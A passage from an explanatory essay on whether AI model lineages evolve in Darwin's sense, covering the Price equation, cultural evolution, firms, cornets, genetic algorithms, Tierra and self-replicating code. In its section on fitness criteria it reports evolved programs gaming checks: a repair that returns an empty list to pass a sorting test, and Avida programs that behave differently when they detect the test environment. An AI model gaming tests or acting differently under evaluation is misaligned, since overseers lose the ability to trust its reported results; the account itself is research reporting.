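The split is less clean when developers treat the lines differently. Suppose they leave A and B alone but lower the descendants of C by 0.30. The average again falls by 0.05, and the Price equation again splits this into +0.10 and −0.15. But one could also average the redesign over the three parent lines without giving C extra weight for its extra descendants. Redesign then contributes −0.10, and the remaining +0.05 goes to selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this second kind of split, because it keeps fitness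 out of the transmission term. Godfrey-Smith replies that it only moves the overlap into the selection term. A three-part version makes the overlap visible:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + Cov(*w*, Δ*z*) + Avg(Δ*z*)

Here the parts are +0.10, −0.05 and −0.10. The middle part exists because the developers changed the line that was spreading fastest. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to assign it to selection or to transmission. A claim about what share of a change came from selection can therefore depend on how the middle part is counted. This could be common in AI, since developers have good reason to work hardest on their most popular models.

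### Fisher's theorem

The trait *z* can be anything, including the number of descendants. Putting *W* in place of *z* turns the selection term into Cov(*w*, *W*). Since *w* is *W* divided by its average, this equals the variance of *W* divided by its average, *W̄*. If descendants leave exactly as many descendants as their parents did, the transmission term is zero and the equation becomes:

Δ*W̄* = Var(*W*) / *W̄*

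This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example, *W* is 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2 and a variance of ⅔, so average fitness should rise by ⅔ ÷ 2 = ⅓. Of the six descendants, one leaves 1 descendant of its own, two leave 2 each and three leave 3 each, which gives an average of 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.33. In later generations the average approaches 3 as line C takes over. Then the variance disappears and the rise stops, because selection among copies can't produce anything fitter than the best variant already present.

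The theorem depends on leaving out the transmission term. If developers redesigned every descendant and each left 0.5 fewer descendants than its parent, average fitness would change by 0.33 − 0.50 = −0.17. A good redesign could instead raise it far more than selection alone could. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the theorem in the same way but then sets it aside for AI, because one redesign may produce a descendant that has little in common with its parent. The theorem doesn't predict whether such a descendant will be fitter. Even among exact copies, fitness may fall if customers' tastes change or a better rival appears, because a copy with its parent's weights may face a different market.

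### What counts as a cause

The Price equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any population in which each descendant has a parent. An AI model trained from scratch joins the population without inheriting weights from any model in it, and the equation as written has no term for such newcomers. One could add a term for them or trace the descent of designs instead of weights. Merged models have several parents, so anyone applying the equation must assign each parent a share of the merged model.

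Even with perfect records, a selection term of +0.10 doesn't show that agreeableness helped any line to spread. Line C may have spread because it was the cheapest, without users noticing how agreeable it was. Selection would then favour low prices, and agreeableness would rise by the same amount because the cheapest line was also agreeable. Biologists call this hitchhiking, or a correlated response, and Darwin's short-beaked pigeons are an example. Luck could also produce the same term, especially with only three lines.

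Okasha proposed to separate luck from selection by comparing each individual's actual number of descendants with the number expected for its kind in its environment. Any deviation from the expected number would count as chance. Godfrey-Smith thinks this falls short, because an individual can leave the expected number by accident. For example, a fast deer that would normally escape a wolf might survive because the wolf trips. The deer does as well as expected, but not because of its speed.

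His own solution is to include the cause in the definition, so that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait partly cause differences in reproduction. He concedes that this is a crude yes-or-no test, but it makes the distinction that the equation cannot. For the three lines, one could test it by offering users models that differ only in agreeableness and seeing which ones they keep.

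Matthen and Ariew (2002) raise a different doubt. People commonly think of fitness as an overall competitive advantage that comes from an individual's heritable traits. Matthen and Ariew point out that knowing one variant is fitter than another in this sense isn't enough to work out how large the resulting change will be. The same problem arises with the three lines. The figure of +0.10 came from counting descendants after they existed, and no one could have calculated it beforehand just from knowing that users prefer agreeable models. A forecast would require estimates of how many descendants each line will leave and how much developers will alter them.

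### Counterexamples to the Lewontin conditions

The Lewontin conditions of variation, heredity and differences in fitness do not guarantee that a population will change, although they appear to. Philosophers have found populations that meet all three conditions and stay the same. Robert Brandon's example, which Godfrey-Smith reproduces, uses wealth. Twelve individuals form six pairs, and the two members of each pair have the same wealth and the same number of offspring.

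| Pair | Parent's wealth | Offspring per parent | Offspring's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0 | none (1.33 if there were any) |

Richer parents tend to have more offspring and richer offspring, and the heritability of wealth is 0.74. Yet the new generation again has four individuals at each level of wealth. In the Price equation, selection contributes about +0.11 and transmission about −0.11, since some offspring end up poorer than their parents. The breeder's equation would have predicted an increase in average wealth, because heritability does not measure this transmission bias.

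Godfrey-Smith's own example has no such bias across the whole population. Three short parents have one short offspring each, and two tall parents have one tall offspring each. A sixth parent is tall and has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Height is heritable on average, and tall parents have more offspring on average. But the tall parents' higher average is due entirely to the sixth parent, which passes on its height less reliably than the others, so half the offspring are short, as in the parents' generation.

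Selection can also produce no change when it favours intermediate individuals. Suppose a gene has two versions, and individuals with one of each are of medium height and leave the most offspring. Their offspring include short and tall individuals as well as medium ones. Height is heritable and fitness varies, but the mix of heights stays the same from generation to generation.

The usual wording of the conditions also leaves out some populations that seem to evolve by natural selection. Suppose two types of cell both split into two, one every day and the other every two days. Every cell has exactly two offspring, but after ten days one cell of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slower type has 32. Lewontin's later version counts offspring and ignores how long they take to appear. This could matter a good deal for AI models, because a company that builds each model on the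 last every three months may outgrow one that does so every year, even if each model has only two successors.

Godfrey-Smith responds that the conditions have been used both as a recipe for predicting change and as a summary for identifying which past changes were due to natural selection. No short formula does both well. A recipe has to simplify, and his assumes separate generations, a trait that partly causes the differences in offspring, and inheritance without a directional bias. It excludes Brandon's population. It also excludes the three lines of AI models, because their developers change every descendant in the same direction.

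His summary is broader, defining evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. It doesn't imply that the population will change, and it allows for other causes alongside selection. If agreeableness did help the three lines spread, natural selection acted among them, even though the average fell because of the developers' redesign.

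## Culture, technology and firms: the first dispute over design, 1985 to 2019

The Price equation can account for redesign, but it doesn't settle whether a population that people keep redesigning still evolves in Darwin's sense. Researchers first argued over that question about human culture. Cooks, instrument makers and managers change what they have learned before they pass it on, usually because they expect the change to help. From the 1980s, some theorists added such changes to their models as another force alongside selection. Others thought the changes so important that selection should no longer be central to the theory.

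### Guided variation and selective copying

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the American scientists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treated culture as information that people acquire from one another, and asked how the mix of variants changes over time. They used the term "guided variation" for cases where someone learns a practice, improves it by trial and error or by thinking about it, and passes on the improved version. In selective copying, which they called "biased transmission", learners choose among existing versions, for example by imitating the most successful person they know.

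Suppose a fishing village uses two designs of hook, and a share *p* of its fishermen use the better one. A simple model of selective copying is:

*p*(new) = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*)

*B* measures how strongly learners prefer the better hook. The product *p*(1 − *p*) appears because learners can choose only if they see both designs. If *B* is 0.2 and half the village uses the better hook, its share rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. From a starting share of 1%, it rises only to about 1.2%. If nobody uses the better hook, its share stays at zero because learners have no one to copy it from.

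With guided variation, some of the fishermen who learned to make the worse hook work out the better one for themselves. If *g* is the share of them who manage it, then:

*p*(new) = *p* + *g*(1 − *p*)

With *g* at 0.1, the share using the better hook again rises from 50% to 55%. But it also rises in a village where nobody starts with that hook, from 0 to 10% in one generation and to 19% in the next. In the Price equation, selective copying belongs to the selection term because users of the better hook have more pupils, while guided variation belongs to the transmission term because pupils end up with different hooks from their teachers.

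How well guided variation works depends on the learners' judgement. If a season's catch is too erratic to show which hook works better, *g* will be close to zero. If the fishermen misread the evidence, they will spread the worse hook.

Philosophers disagreed about how to interpret such models. Tim Lewens read them as "population thinking", meaning that they track how common each variant is, without implying that cultural items evolve by natural selection. In *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Houkes (2012) agrees that this describes some recent models of particular cultural patterns, but doubts that they add much to what specialists could already explain. He thinks supporters of dual-inheritance theory are more ambitious when they discuss tools and techniques that improve over many generations, because there they do seem to mean adaptation.

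### Whether cultural change is Lamarckian

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought animals passed on characteristics they acquired during life. A craftsman who improves a hook and teaches the improved version seems to do the same. Many social scientists have therefore called cultural evolution Lamarckian, often implying that it can't be Darwinian.

Kronfeldner (2007), in *Is cultural evolution Lamarckian?*, separates three ideas that the word "Lamarckian" can refer to. The first is the inheritance of acquired characteristics. The second is directed change, in which new variants arise in response to a need. The third is transformational change, in which a population changes because each of its members changes, as a school class grows taller every year. Darwin's theory is variational, meaning that it explains change by shifts in the proportions of different variants. Kronfeldner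 argues that a system can have both acquired inheritance and directed change and still be variational. If ten craftsmen alter their hooks in ten different ways, and most apprentices go to the two whose hooks catch the most fish, selection shifts the proportions of the designs even though every alteration was deliberate. If all ten had worked out the same improvement, the change would have been transformational.

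The British economist Geoffrey Hodgson thinks the Lamarckian label is misleading. His 2011 comment *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* disputes the claim quoted in its title. It starts with a dog that catches fleas and gives some to another dog. Nobody calls this the inheritance of an acquired characteristic. Hodgson uses Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors to tell inheritance from infection. He argues that the replicators in society are habits, which individuals carry, and routines, which organisations carry.

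Hodgson admits that behaviour can change habits. A student of a foreign language imitates her teacher until the right responses become habitual, so behaviour she acquired has altered one of her replicators. Hodgson calls this link a "causal cul-de-sac" because, he argues, it lets the student keep the ability but plays no part in passing it on. That is hard to accept if the student later teaches, because her pupils then imitate behaviour that comes from the habit she formed, including any improvement she made. His stronger argument is that a system in which every experience altered the inherited instructions would soon lose the information that had proved useful, so acquired inheritance has to be limited if complexity is to build up.

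The Dutch philosopher Buskes (2013) also considers Lamarckian inheritance and guided variation, and concludes that they make culture different from biology but not un-Darwinian. Lamarckian inheritance comes up again with AI models, because a fine-tuned descendant starts from the weights that its parent's training changed.

### Cultural attraction

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more basic objection, that much of culture doesn't spread by copying. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student taking notes usually writes it correctly, because she rebuilds the word from what she already knows. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber give this example and several others in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014). A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she can't imitate its meaning. She has to infer that the word covers other dogs besides the terrier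 in front of her, but not cats.

If many people reconstruct what they learn in similar ways, their versions converge on particular forms, which Sperber called attractors. People's colour vision is much alike, so children settle on roughly the same typical red, whatever samples they saw when they learned the word. Colour vision does less to fix what counts as "crimson", and people's ideas of it vary more.

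A tradition can survive for centuries despite poor copying if everyone corrects it in the same direction, so its survival doesn't prove that people copied it accurately. Averaging over several teachers, or following the same few admired people, can also make up for poor copying, and selection models can include both. But those habits preserve whatever is already common, whereas a shared bias in how people reconstruct a tradition favours one particular form.

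Claidière and colleagues illustrate the point with two pronunciations of the word "data" in an imaginary English-speaking community. The Latin-sounding "dar-ta" comes first, but "day-ta" fits English better. The table shows how many utterances of each pronunciation one utterance prompts at the next step.

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" prompts | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" prompts | 0.1 | 5 |

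At the start, one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta". After one step its share is about 44%, because every "dar-ta" prompts four utterances of "day-ta". By the fortieth step the mix has settled at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta".

Both pronunciations are equally good at producing more of their own kind, with a score of 5 each, so reproductive success in that sense can't explain why one of them dominates. The more common pronunciation, "day-ta", even has fewer descendants if we apply the Price equation and count every utterance that another one prompts as its descendant. It leaves only 5.1, while "dar-ta" leaves 9. At the final mix, selection therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the share of "dar-ta" at every step, and biased rebuilding removes the same amount.

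If each kind almost never prompted the other, only the rates at which each reproduces itself would matter, and the faster one would take over. Claidière and colleagues therefore present selection as a special case of attraction. They ask how much of an attraction is due to selection, and expect the share to vary between traits. Guided variation is another special case. A fisherman who imagines how a new hook will behave is rebuilding with a bias, and so is someone who unintentionally tidies up a half-remembered story.

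The "data" figures are invented, but there is some real evidence. Where custom leaves painters free to choose, portraits tend over time to show sitters looking straight at the viewer. Claidière and colleagues attribute this to people's sensitivity to direct gaze. The trend alone can't show whether painters altered what they had learned or copied direct-gaze portraits more often. The researchers also cite an experiment with zebra finches that helps separate these two explanations. A male finch raised without a tutor sings an abnormal song. Young males that learn from him imitate it with changes that bring it closer to normal, and after three or four generations of learners the song resembles that of wild birds. Some of these young males had only one tutor, so they had no other songs to choose from.

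Attraction theory also has a drawback. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that an attractor is a statistical pattern that still has to be explained by psychology or environment. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) points out that their definition of attraction covers every instance of cultural change, so describing a change as attraction adds very little information. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replies to critics of the theory that the disagreement about how people transmit culture is real. In his view, people rely less on imitation and teaching than on argument, communication and selective trust, none of which necessarily has the function of reproducing ideas faithfully.

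### Firms, routines and bankruptcy

In economics the dispute was about firms. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published influential models in which firms follow routines, look for better ones and grow or shrink with their profits. Hodgson and the Danish economist Thorbjørn Knudsen developed this approach into a general programme, often called generalized Darwinism. They argue that variation, selection and inheritance apply to social and economic entities as well as living ones, though the details differ. They accept that a firm can change its own routines, as in Nelson and Winter's models. In their terms, a routine for checking deliveries is a replicator and the firm that uses it is an interactor. The routine spreads if the firm grows or if other firms adopt it.

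The German economist Ulrich Witt was among the critics of this programme, who objected that people in an economy anticipate selection. A manager who expects customers to reject a product alters or drops it before any customer has seen it, so expectations about selection shape the variants, whereas mutations don't anticipate which animals birds will eat. A theory that treats variation and selection as separate steps may therefore describe a firm correctly but miss most of the reason for its success, which is what the manager knew. Defenders can answer that they meant the three principles only to organise economics, not to replace it, a claim that is easier to defend but less informative.

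In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. He grants that firms compete, occasionally spin off new firms, and die. But much of a firm's character comes from its leading people, who can't be copied into a new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, the effects of selection can build up over only about four generations. DNA is copied far more accurately, with roughly one error per hundred million letters per generation. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and it lasts long enough for other useful genes to come to depend on it.

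A single round of elimination is much weaker. Stars that burn for a long time are more likely to be in the sky tonight, but their long life doesn't make new stars burn longer. Bankruptcy similarly removes incompetent firms without building competent ones. Yudkowsky measures the effect of selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If half of all firms fail in each generation, survival supplies one bit per generation, and ten generations can pick out one design in about a thousand. He thinks a complex feature of a firm may take hundreds of bits to specify, and human intelligence must have supplied nearly all of them.

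His conditions for complex adaptation are accordingly much stricter than Lewontin's:

- entities that replicate, with substantial variation in both their characteristics and their reproduction;
- a lasting correlation between the two;
- accurate heredity over many generations;
- frequent births of a large part of the breeding population;
- all of this through many repetitions.

Firms don't meet natural selection's requirements for heredity and number of generations. Yudkowsky also describes machines that could be designed not to meet its requirement for variation. The building instructions of tiny self-copying devices could be encrypted so that one wrong bit scrambles everything. Almost any copying error would produce a device that doesn't work, so selection would have almost no working variants to act on.

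Two readers who commented on the essay exposed limits in its argument. One imagined self-copying devices with a circuit that stops them after a while. A single mutant without a working circuit could keep multiplying indefinitely, which would be a disaster even though selection had built nothing complex. The other reader observed that firms copy successful ideas from each other without reproducing. The lines of descent are longer if we count routines instead of firms. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, has passed from business to business for more than five hundred years. But people designed the bookkeeping too, so this example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about where complex features come from.

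### Cornets and rolling wheels

For a long time, these arguments were made with little measurement. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) noted that about forty years after the idea that culture evolves was introduced, journals of sociology, politics and history were still not full of calculations of cultural fitness or heritability. Nettle is a behavioural scientist who had co-written a paper applying the Price equation to culture. Two studies of technology did produce data, one on lines of descent and one on the role of understanding.

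Niles Eldredge, an American palaeontologist, owned hundreds of cornets, compact relatives of the trumpet, and tried to draw their family tree as he would for fossils. The method assumes that species which share an unusual feature usually inherited it from a common ancestor. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post on evolutionary trees and networks, reproduces his first attempt, which used 17 features of 36 instruments. The resulting diagram looked more like a bush than a tree, with bursts in which the same features appeared in many lines.

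Makers had borrowed from each other. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player's left hand a better grip. The design became popular in Britain almost at once. By the 1860s makers were also putting left-hand bells on cheaper cornets that still had an older type of valve. Anyone who took the left-hand bell as a sign of common descent would group these instruments wrongly. Makers could also revive a design from old instruments and drawings. A style with a deep bend in the bell dominated the late nineteenth century, almost vanished around 1900 when tastes changed, and returned much later in this way.

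In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They analysed the same data in three ways: one method built a tree from overall similarity, another looked for the trees that needed the fewest changes, and the third allowed links between branches. They drew these links onto the similarity tree and kept only those supported by at least one feature in the fewest-changes trees. According to *Cornets*, other researchers probably could not repeat this procedure, so the individual links are uncertain. However, the history of the left-hand bell independently shows that borrowing took place.

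Borrowing is a problem for family trees, although Gray, Greenhill and Ross, who recommend tree-building methods for the study of culture, note that biological evolution is often far from tree-like too. It is much less of a problem for selection, because players and makers were still copying selectively when they preferred the left-hand bell to the right-hand one. But a cornet with Courtois's bell and an older maker's valves has more than one parent, which complicates any calculation of selection, as it does for merged AI models.

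In the second study, published in 2019, the French researcher Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, tested how much makers need to understand. They gave students in Lille a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel turns faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it accelerates better at the start if its centre of mass is high.

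Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and then predicted which of two wheels would win in each of ten pairs. The next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds. There were 14 chains of five students, and each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did. On their last attempt, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The best possible speed was around 154. Understanding did not improve, as the average score on the prediction test was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

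In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for their successor. This made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 one about the centre of mass, and 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students whose inherited theory covered only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

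So people can improve a design across generations without understanding it better, which counts against the assumption that a well-made object must have been made by someone who knew why it worked. But the variation wasn't blind. Olivier Morin, the attraction theorist, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students had avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel. Boyd replied that, on balance, the evidence still favours accumulated small improvements over individual intelligence.

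The experiment's design also limits what the results can show about selection. Every student had one successor, so no student's wheels left more descendants than another's. Any selection happened within each student's five attempts, when they chose which settings to keep and pass on. No student made all 25 attempts alone, so the results can't show that a chain of people does better than one persistent person.

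### Darwinian spaces

By the 2000s there were good examples of culture that fitted Darwin's theory and good examples that did not. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith proposed treating the fit as a matter of degree. He described populations as points in a space with several dimensions. Those that match the clearest biological cases on most dimensions are "paradigm" cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are more or less marginal. The table lists his main dimensions, with several examples from the disputes above.

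| Dimension | Clear case | Marginal case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of heredity | DNA, with few copying errors | A folktale that each teller rebuilds |
| Supply of variation | Mutation and sexual reproduction | Most computer viruses, which copy themselves unchanged |
| Smoothness: whether small changes have small effects on fitness | A slightly longer leg | Encrypted instructions that one wrong bit ruins |
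| Dependence of success on the individual's own features | A moth whose colour hides it | A body cell that survives because of where it is |
| Competition | Offspring that take places others would have had | Bacteria with more broth than they can use |
| Bottleneck: whether each new individual starts small | An animal that grows from one cell | A firm that spins off a whole division |
| Reproductive specialisation | Animals, in which only eggs and sperm found new bodies | Slime moulds |
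| Integration of parts | An animal whose organs need each other | A mat of algae that survives in pieces |

The dimensions matter because they affect how much selection can achieve. Smoothness lets a population improve by small steps, without passing through useless designs. A population whose members succeed mostly by luck or location will change, but it won't become better adapted. The last three dimensions concern reproduction. When an animal grows from a single cell, a mutation in that cell reaches every part of the new body, so selection can act on its effect on the whole animal. A firm that splits off a division passes on hundreds of practices at once, most of them already different from one another.

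Boudry and Friederich, who later placed AI in such a space, add the direction of inheritance as a dimension. In the clearest cases, characteristics pass only from parents to offspring. The more they also pass sideways, as with the left-hand bell, the more tangled the lines of descent become, and the less selection among those lines can explain. They think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct change, because designers can replace a thing entirely where selection would have to modify it gradually.

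A population can also move through the space. Godfrey-Smith describes the cells of an animal's body as "de-Darwinized". Their ancestors lived and reproduced independently, but in an animal only eggs and sperm have descendants that outlive the body. A liver cell can outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants still die with the animal. Cancer partly reverses this change.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett extended this idea to culture in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Boudry and Friederich report that he advised being Darwinian about Darwinism itself, which meant expecting intermediate cases instead of a sharp boundary. Dennett argued that human culture began close to the Darwinian end. Early words and habits spread because they were good at spreading, much as viruses do, and the people who carried them had little idea why. As people came to understand more, they looked for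 improvements more deliberately and planned more from the top down, which de-Darwinized their culture. Dennett compared a termite mound with a similar-looking church by the architect Antoni Gaudí. No termite has a plan of the mound, but Gaudí had drawings and arguments for his church before construction began.

On this account, the students in Lille fall somewhere in between. They had goals and some sound intuitions, but no adequate theory of the wheel. Cornet makers are closer to design, although they too were bad at predicting which models would sell. Guided variation, attraction and selection can all operate in the same population, in proportions that change as its members learn.

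Treating Darwinian status as a matter of degree helps clarify what two people disagree about, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how Darwinian a population is. Godfrey-Smith gives no rule for combining the dimensions, so someone who cares most about accurate heredity will rank a population differently from someone who cares most about competition. A cornet built from drawings is a very accurate copy, but its ancestry is too tangled to trace. Whether it is a good Darwinian case depends on whether one wants to know why left-hand bells became common or who first thought of putting the bell there.

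## Evolution inside computers and its relation to machine learning, 1987 to 2025

Researchers who run evolution inside a computer can record every copy and every change and decide how new variants arise, whereas Eldredge had to work out from old instruments which cornet makers had copied each other. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Taylor and colleagues recount that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to train a program by mutation and feedback from a human experimenter. At Princeton between 1953 and 1956, Nils Aall Barricelli simulated rows of cells that changed by simple rules, and saw self-reproducing patterns and parasites. But for the next thirty years, most researchers treated evolution as a tool for finding good designs.

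### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The best-known tool of this kind is the genetic algorithm, which the American computer scientist John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg, and its driver has to choose among six parcels.

| Parcel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Fee (£) | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

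A string of six digits can represent a load, with 1 for a parcel that goes in the van and 0 for one that stays behind. The algorithm then works like this:

1. The program creates a population of random strings, say 100 of them.
2. It scores each string with a fitness function, which here is the total fee, or zero if the load is too heavy.
3. It draws pairs of parents at random, giving strings with higher scores a better chance.
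4. It cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends, which produces two children. It also flips a digit now and then.
5. The children replace the old population, and the program goes back to step 2.

The string 110000 (parcels A and B) earns £17, and 001011 (C, E and F) earns £16. If the program cuts both strings after the fifth digit and swaps their last digits, one child is 110001. That load weighs exactly 10 kg and earns £18, more than either parent. The other child, 001010, earns only £15 and will probably leave fewer descendants.

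The cuts and flips are made without regard to their effects, but a person decides what counts as success. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. According to *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, such algorithms rival human designers at tasks such as steering finless rockets and patching faulty software, though their solutions tend to be limited in complexity. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems from 2025, keep the cycle of scoring and copying but have a language model propose the changes.

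### Programs that met the wrong criterion

A fitness function rewards what its author wrote down, which may differ from what the author wanted. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about times evolution had surprised them, received 90 and published 32. Because they asked only for surprises, the collection can't show how common surprises are, but two of the stories show how the mismatch arises.

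In the first, researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a program that was supposed to sort lists of numbers. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The second case comes from Charles Ofria, who works with Avida. In this system, self-copying programs earn extra running time by doing calculations. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study something else. Avida measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved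 not to copy when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Some programs evolved to do the speed-raising calculations only part of the time, so they could pass the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main environment along each line of descent. Ofria had full control over which programs survived, as the commercial poultry breeders did over their hens, and he too got a trait he was trying to avoid. The programs were not aware of being tested, but deleting the ones that copied fast in the test left any that copied fast only elsewhere.

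### Evolution without a stated criterion

The American ecologist Thomas Ray used no fitness function in Tierra, a system he first ran in 1990. He wrote an "ancestor" program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free memory. The computer gave each program turns on the processor, introduced occasional errors, and removed old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray did not score the programs on any task, but those that copied themselves quickly left more descendants.

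Parasites soon appeared. Some were only 45 instructions long, because they had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They multiplied quickly while hosts were common and did badly when hosts were rare. Hosts that the parasites couldn't exploit then evolved, followed by hosts that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among Tierra's programs. Ray had designed the first replicator, the language and the rules of the environment, but he had not designed parasitism or selected for it.

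Taylor and colleagues point out that many such systems produce a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness are evidently not enough to sustain novelty, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that digital worlds also need more realistic energy, matter and ecology.

Ray supplied the first replicator himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. Most byte values do nothing. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and cut it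 in half. Code and data shared the same bytes, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The number of programs stayed the same, and the researchers did not score them.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, copies of a self-replicating program took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. They also checked whether the replicators had been there from the start. Of 1,000 soups that ran for only 128 rounds, 3 had a takeover. When the researchers added one handwritten replicator at the beginning, 22% did, so 128 rounds is often long enough for a replicator to spread. In the long runs, takeovers were at least as common without random mutation, at about 50%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

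Two of the same researchers helped to revise that conclusion two years later. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. The test ran a program repeatedly with random partners and checked whether the program still copied itself. This let them compare the soup with methods that generated random programs one after another.

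| Source of the programs | Programs tested for each replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Interaction was about six times as efficient as pure chance at producing replicators, but chance with a better mix of bytes was far more efficient than interaction. The researchers chose that mix knowing what a replicator needs, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in an unaided soup. It does, however, remove the reason for thinking that interaction is unusually good at producing replicators.

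Interaction is still necessary for replicators to spread, because an isolated program can't overwrite anything but itself. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that joined previously copied pieces of code into longer ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. In Lewontin's terms, the soup has plenty of variation at the start but very little heredity. Selection explains why a replicator becomes common, but not how the first one came about, which depends heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. No replicators arose from random code in billions of executions, although those inserted by hand often took over.

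### Learning that is not inherited

Unlike all these programs, animals learn during their lives, and most of what they learn is lost when they die. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a genetic algorithm to show that such learning can still affect which genes spread.

Their imaginary organisms had 20 genes, each of which set one connection in a small neural network. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations was useful. A network with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not build the correct network step by step.

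The trick was to let genes leave some connections open. Each gene could be correct, incorrect or undecided, and in the starting population of 1,000 organisms about half the genes were undecided, a quarter correct and a quarter incorrect. Every organism then had 1,000 trials in which it guessed its undecided connections at random. If it hit on the right combination, it stopped guessing. Its chance of becoming a parent depended on *n*, the number of trials it had left:

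fitness = 1 + 19*n*/1000

An organism born with every connection correct had a fitness of 20, one that succeeded halfway through its trials had 10.5, and one that never succeeded had 1.

A single incorrect gene made success impossible. At the start, the share of organisms with no incorrect genes was (¾)²⁰, or about 0.3%, roughly three in the whole population. A typical organism of this kind had 13 undecided genes and therefore 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations to search, so 1,000 guesses gave it a chance of about 11%, far better than one in a million. Once an organism succeeded, its descendants with more correct genes tended to succeed sooner and leave more offspring.

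Correct genes spread and incorrect ones disappeared, although no organism passed on anything it had learned. Many genes remained undecided, partly because an organism with five undecided genes and the rest correct needs only about 32 guesses on average, which barely reduces its fitness. The model's assumptions favour learning, since the target never changes and organisms recognise success when they find it.

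In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) calls this "nonheritable learning" and suggests that the psychologist James Mark Baldwin may have been the first to see its importance, in 1896. Frank contrasts it with heritable learning, in which descendants start from what their parents learned, as a fine-tuned model does. He argues that when learning is not inherited, selection favours starting points from which individuals learn well, whereas inherited learning lets selection favour the learned solutions themselves.

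### Whether gradient descent is selection

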